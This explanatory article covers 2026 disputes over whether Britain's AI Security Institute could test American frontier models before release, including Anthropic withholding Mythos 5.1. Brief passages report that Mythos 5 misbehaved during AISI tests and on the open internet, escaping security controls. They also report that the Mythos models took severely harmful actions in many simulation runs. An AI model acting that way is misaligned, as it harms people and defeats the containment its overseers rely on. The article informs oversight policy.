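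Later in June, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked, rather than ordered, OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed. The company and the administration both considered the model about as capable as Mythos, according to a source in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI announced the restriction on 26 June, and hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of Mythos 5, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). That day, OpenAI executives said the voluntary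 process promised in the executive order didn't exist yet.

In July CNBC reported that the government also had to approve the partners in Project Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's similar program, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. A US official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". That may have been legally correct, but the government had just taken two of Anthropic's products off the market, three days after Anthropic launched one of them in collaboration with the government. Anthropic would have been reckless to treat the next request as optional.

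### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The two are again a single model with two levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5.1, but Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, who at first were all at American organizations.

About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI, though it had given access to similar American organizations. In its system card, Anthropic named the American evaluator METR as an outside tester. Press reports discussed only Mythos 5.1, so it is unclear whether AISI had a chance to test the public version's safeguards before launch.

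In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) called this the first time that Anthropic had bypassed AISI, and ITPro described it similarly. Both overlooked Claude 3, which Anthropic launched in March 2024 before AISI had tested it. But AISI was only four months old then. By 2026 it had two years of experience with Anthropic's models, so a lack of time or working arrangements was a much less likely reason for leaving AISI out.

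The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Andy Burnham about the report in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Cabinet Office avoided criticizing Anthropic. A spokesperson told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with the company and that "only last week" the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release. That test took place at about the time Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing it first.

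### The request and its reversal

On 22 September Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations in New York. On the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

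Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to the three models released on 22 September and counted it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. This may be correct, but the date of the request isn't public, so AISI could have tested one or more of the three models before it arrived.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to questions. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits private lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, for the reversal,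 which it says also covered Google DeepMind. Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so either Google had received a similar request or The Telegraph was describing the new policy more broadly.

It isn't known what Narayan offered, if anything. He doesn't seem to have promised lenient regulation, because he was preparing to say in a speech the next day that the companies couldn't be left to regulate themselves. Trump had recently presided over AI companies' signing of a self-regulation pact. The administration apparently restored access while the two governments still disagreed about regulation.

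*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI had gone without Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days by then, and the request may have predated Politico's report.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1

Anthropic may have been following a US government instruction to leave AISI out. When it launched Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". It evidently wanted to share the model more widely and expected Washington to help decide who got it. But Anthropic was writing about organizations that would use the model after launch, and AISI normally tests models before launch. Anthropic didn't mention AISI or say it had received such an instruction.

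Butcher writes that the White House ordered the companies in September to stop sharing models with Britain, "prompting" Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. This is doubtful because Anthropic released the model on September 1, and any instruction that kept AISI from testing it beforehand must have come in August or earlier. The request that Politico reported may date from then, or the White House may have made a separate, earlier request about Mythos 5.1, but neither is confirmed.

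Perhaps nobody gave an instruction, and the June controls had also made Anthropic cautious. Those controls were specifically about foreigners, and AISI is part of a foreign government. Anthropic had also been fighting the administration's attempt to blacklist it as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's caution would help explain why OpenAI behaved differently. OpenAI had agreed to a polite request about GPT-5.6, and the government had never made OpenAI withdraw a model, so the company may have felt safer sharing Astra with Britain.

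This explanation is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of Mythos 5 in late July, weeks after the controls ended. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organizations after a US review, yet AISI could still test it. Anthropic may have thought that the government had settled Mythos 5's status in July and that a new model needed new approval. The administration had also met technology companies on 4 August to finalize a security review for unreleased models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). If that review created new expectations about foreign testers, it would explain the change between July and September.

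Anthropic also had its own reason to keep AISI away, because Mythos 5 had misbehaved in AISI's July tests. In August Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behavior. It paused some outside tests of hacking ability while it improved containment and monitoring, and in September it was still reviewing AISI's records of the episode. Anthropic might have wanted to finish that work before giving AISI a newer model, or simply to avoid more bad publicity.

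But a general pause should have affected American testers too, and the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given access to similar organizations in the United States. Some of them may have been doing different work. METR, for example, doesn't specialize in hacking. Still, the testers' nationality seems to have mattered more than the kind of test.

Anthropic's silence is only weak evidence of why it left AISI out. Anthropic wouldn't want to publicly blame the White House if it was obeying a request, or to admit it if its reasons were selfish. But if it had been waiting for better containment, it could have said so without offending anyone and would have looked responsible, so its silence makes that more innocent explanation a little less likely.

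American pressure probably caused the decision. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic received an instruction or only anticipated one, and the difference may not have been clear inside the company either. Because officials could withdraw a product at 90 minutes' notice, they didn't need to state everything they wanted.

British officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described a related fear in Britain, that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier AI. That fear fits the evidence better. Protectionism usually benefits the companies it protects, but Anthropic gained no obvious business by keeping foreign organizations from using Mythos 5.1, and it said it wanted to give them access. The restriction did benefit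 American users of the model, who could look for flaws in their systems before foreigners could. The officials spoke to the Financial Times before Politico reported the White House's request, so they may have blamed the companies for a decision that was at least partly the government's.

### Whether there was a standing policy

A senior US official told Politico that the White House made the request because the developers are American companies, and that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If that is true, AISI would not have tested any recent American model before the US government did.

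| Model | Release in 2026 | AISI's access before release | US government's known role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Announced 7 April | Yes | Still discussing its own agencies' use on 16 April |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes, according to a British minister | Worked with Anthropic on the release of Mythos 5; imposed export controls three days later |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited release announced 26 June | Yes | Asked OpenAI to limit the release |
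| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | Worked with Anthropic on who could use it |
| GPT-6 Astra | About the start of September | Yes | Unknown |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear | Asked for US tests before British ones, on an unknown date |

The GPT-6 Astra test rules out a policy of withholding every model from Britain until release, but it is consistent with the official's description of an American review followed by sharing with partners. American agencies may have finished reviewing Astra early enough for AISI to test it before launch. OpenAI's delays to Astra would also have left more time for the two governments to test it in turn.

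Even so, the policy can't have been as old as the official implied. In late June, OpenAI's executives said the government had no working process for companies to follow, and in early August officials were still finalizing one. So "every new frontier model" could mean only the few released after that. The official may have been presenting a recent decision as an old routine, perhaps to make it look less like a snub to Britain two days after Trump met Burnham. Or the administration may have had an informal expectation that it enforced strictly with Anthropic and loosely with OpenAI. The review's details were secret enough that even a company trying to comply might have misjudged what the government wanted.

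The administration's October reversal also fits a new and unsettled policy better than an established one.

### The American case for going first

The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The concern is reasonable for a model like Mythos. When a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, whoever has it first can attack systems that nobody else yet knows how to repair. American agencies could use the delay to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Each additional tester also makes it more likely that someone will leak a flaw or steal a login.

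AISI's terms of access strengthen this worry, because the companies had agreed not to log its tests. The July tests also showed that AISI's experiments could go wrong. American officials could trust Britain, one of America's closest allies, and still think that fewer people should have such a model in its first weeks.

But the precaution would have protected less than it seemed to. Anthropic began selling Fable 5.1 to the public on the day it released Mythos 5.1, and the two differ only in their safeguards, so a skilled attacker anywhere could start looking for a jailbreak that day. Dozens of private organizations had received earlier Mythos models, so giving AISI access would have only slightly increased the number of places where something could leak. The companies themselves may be the weakest point. Geoffrey Irving, whom Butcher describes as a former chief scientist at AISI, told The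 Guardian that their security wouldn't stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

Washington would also lose a good tester. AISI has several times CAISI's funding, and with GPT-5.6 it quickly found jailbreaks that OpenAI had missed. If the purpose is to make American systems safer, it would make sense to have AISI look for weaknesses at the same time as the American agencies. The two institutes had already tested models together in 2024.

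Britain could still test a model before its release even if American agencies reviewed it first. Under the executive order, companies would share a model 30 days before wide release. If American agencies took two weeks, AISI could have the other two, which is more than it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. But if a company finished a model late, or an agency took the whole month, Britain would have no time to test it before release. The request as Politico reported it set no limit on how long the American tests could last.

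### What Britain loses by testing later

Ticong makes the main argument for early access. AISI can still find problems after a release, but by then it is too late for the company to change the safeguards before anyone depends on them. The repairs OpenAI made before launching ChatGPT Agent in 2025 are the best example of what early testing makes possible.

Mythos 5.1 is a less clear case. Anthropic was giving it only to vetted organizations and had relaxed its safeguards, so AISI had less reason to look for jailbreaks. A test could have been more useful for studying how the model behaved when nobody was misusing it. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in one set of simulations, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but warned that these figures don't predict how often such actions happen in real use. AISI had seen the earlier model misbehave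 on the open internet, so it was well placed to check whether the new one was better. The 30% rate was also high enough to give outsiders good reason to want to examine the model before its release.

Early tests also give the British government information, as they did with Mythos Preview in April. If American agencies had been the only ones to test that model, Britain would have had to wait for them to share their findings, and they might have withheld anything that revealed a weakness in American systems.

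### Access since October

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Organizations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2 through programs Anthropic had recently expanded (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic included a METR report on Mythos 5.2's abilities in the system card (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1, tested either 5.2 model before release, or tested OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The reported reversal therefore shows that the companies had permission to share models again, but not that they did.

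The British government does not reliably disclose which models AISI tests. In January 2026 Narayan told an MP that the government did not give a "running commentary" on this, according to Parallel Parliament. Yet a minister named Mythos and Fable in June, when peers were worried about British access, and the Cabinet Office named GPT-6 Astra in September, when the press was asking about Mythos 5.1. The government seems to relax its rule when it wants to show that Britain still has access. It faced no such pressure in November, so it could have stayed quiet even if AISI had tested all the new models.

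AISI's directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and the government published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read two passages aloud to a parliamentary committee, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In one, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. In the other, they warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they were highly uncertain. AISI also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

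The first passage Burnham read raises a problem for AISI's access to models, though neither passage is about that access. A company that uses a new model to build the next one may be taking risks with it months before it has anything to release, so AISI could test every model before customers get it and still be too late. Burnham told the committee that independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and that they might be "embedded within the AI labs". Embedding them could solve the timing problem, but it would require much more from the companies than the access the White House had interrupted. American officials who objected to British testers using a remote connection might object more strongly to them working inside the labs.

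Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue instead that, after the autumn, AISI can no longer take early access for granted and should also build up work that depends less on the labs, such as helping British firms that check AI systems and researching ways to verify what AI agents do. This would give AISI something useful to do if Washington objected again. But much of AISI's skill comes from years of practice on unreleased models and would be hard to maintain for long without them.
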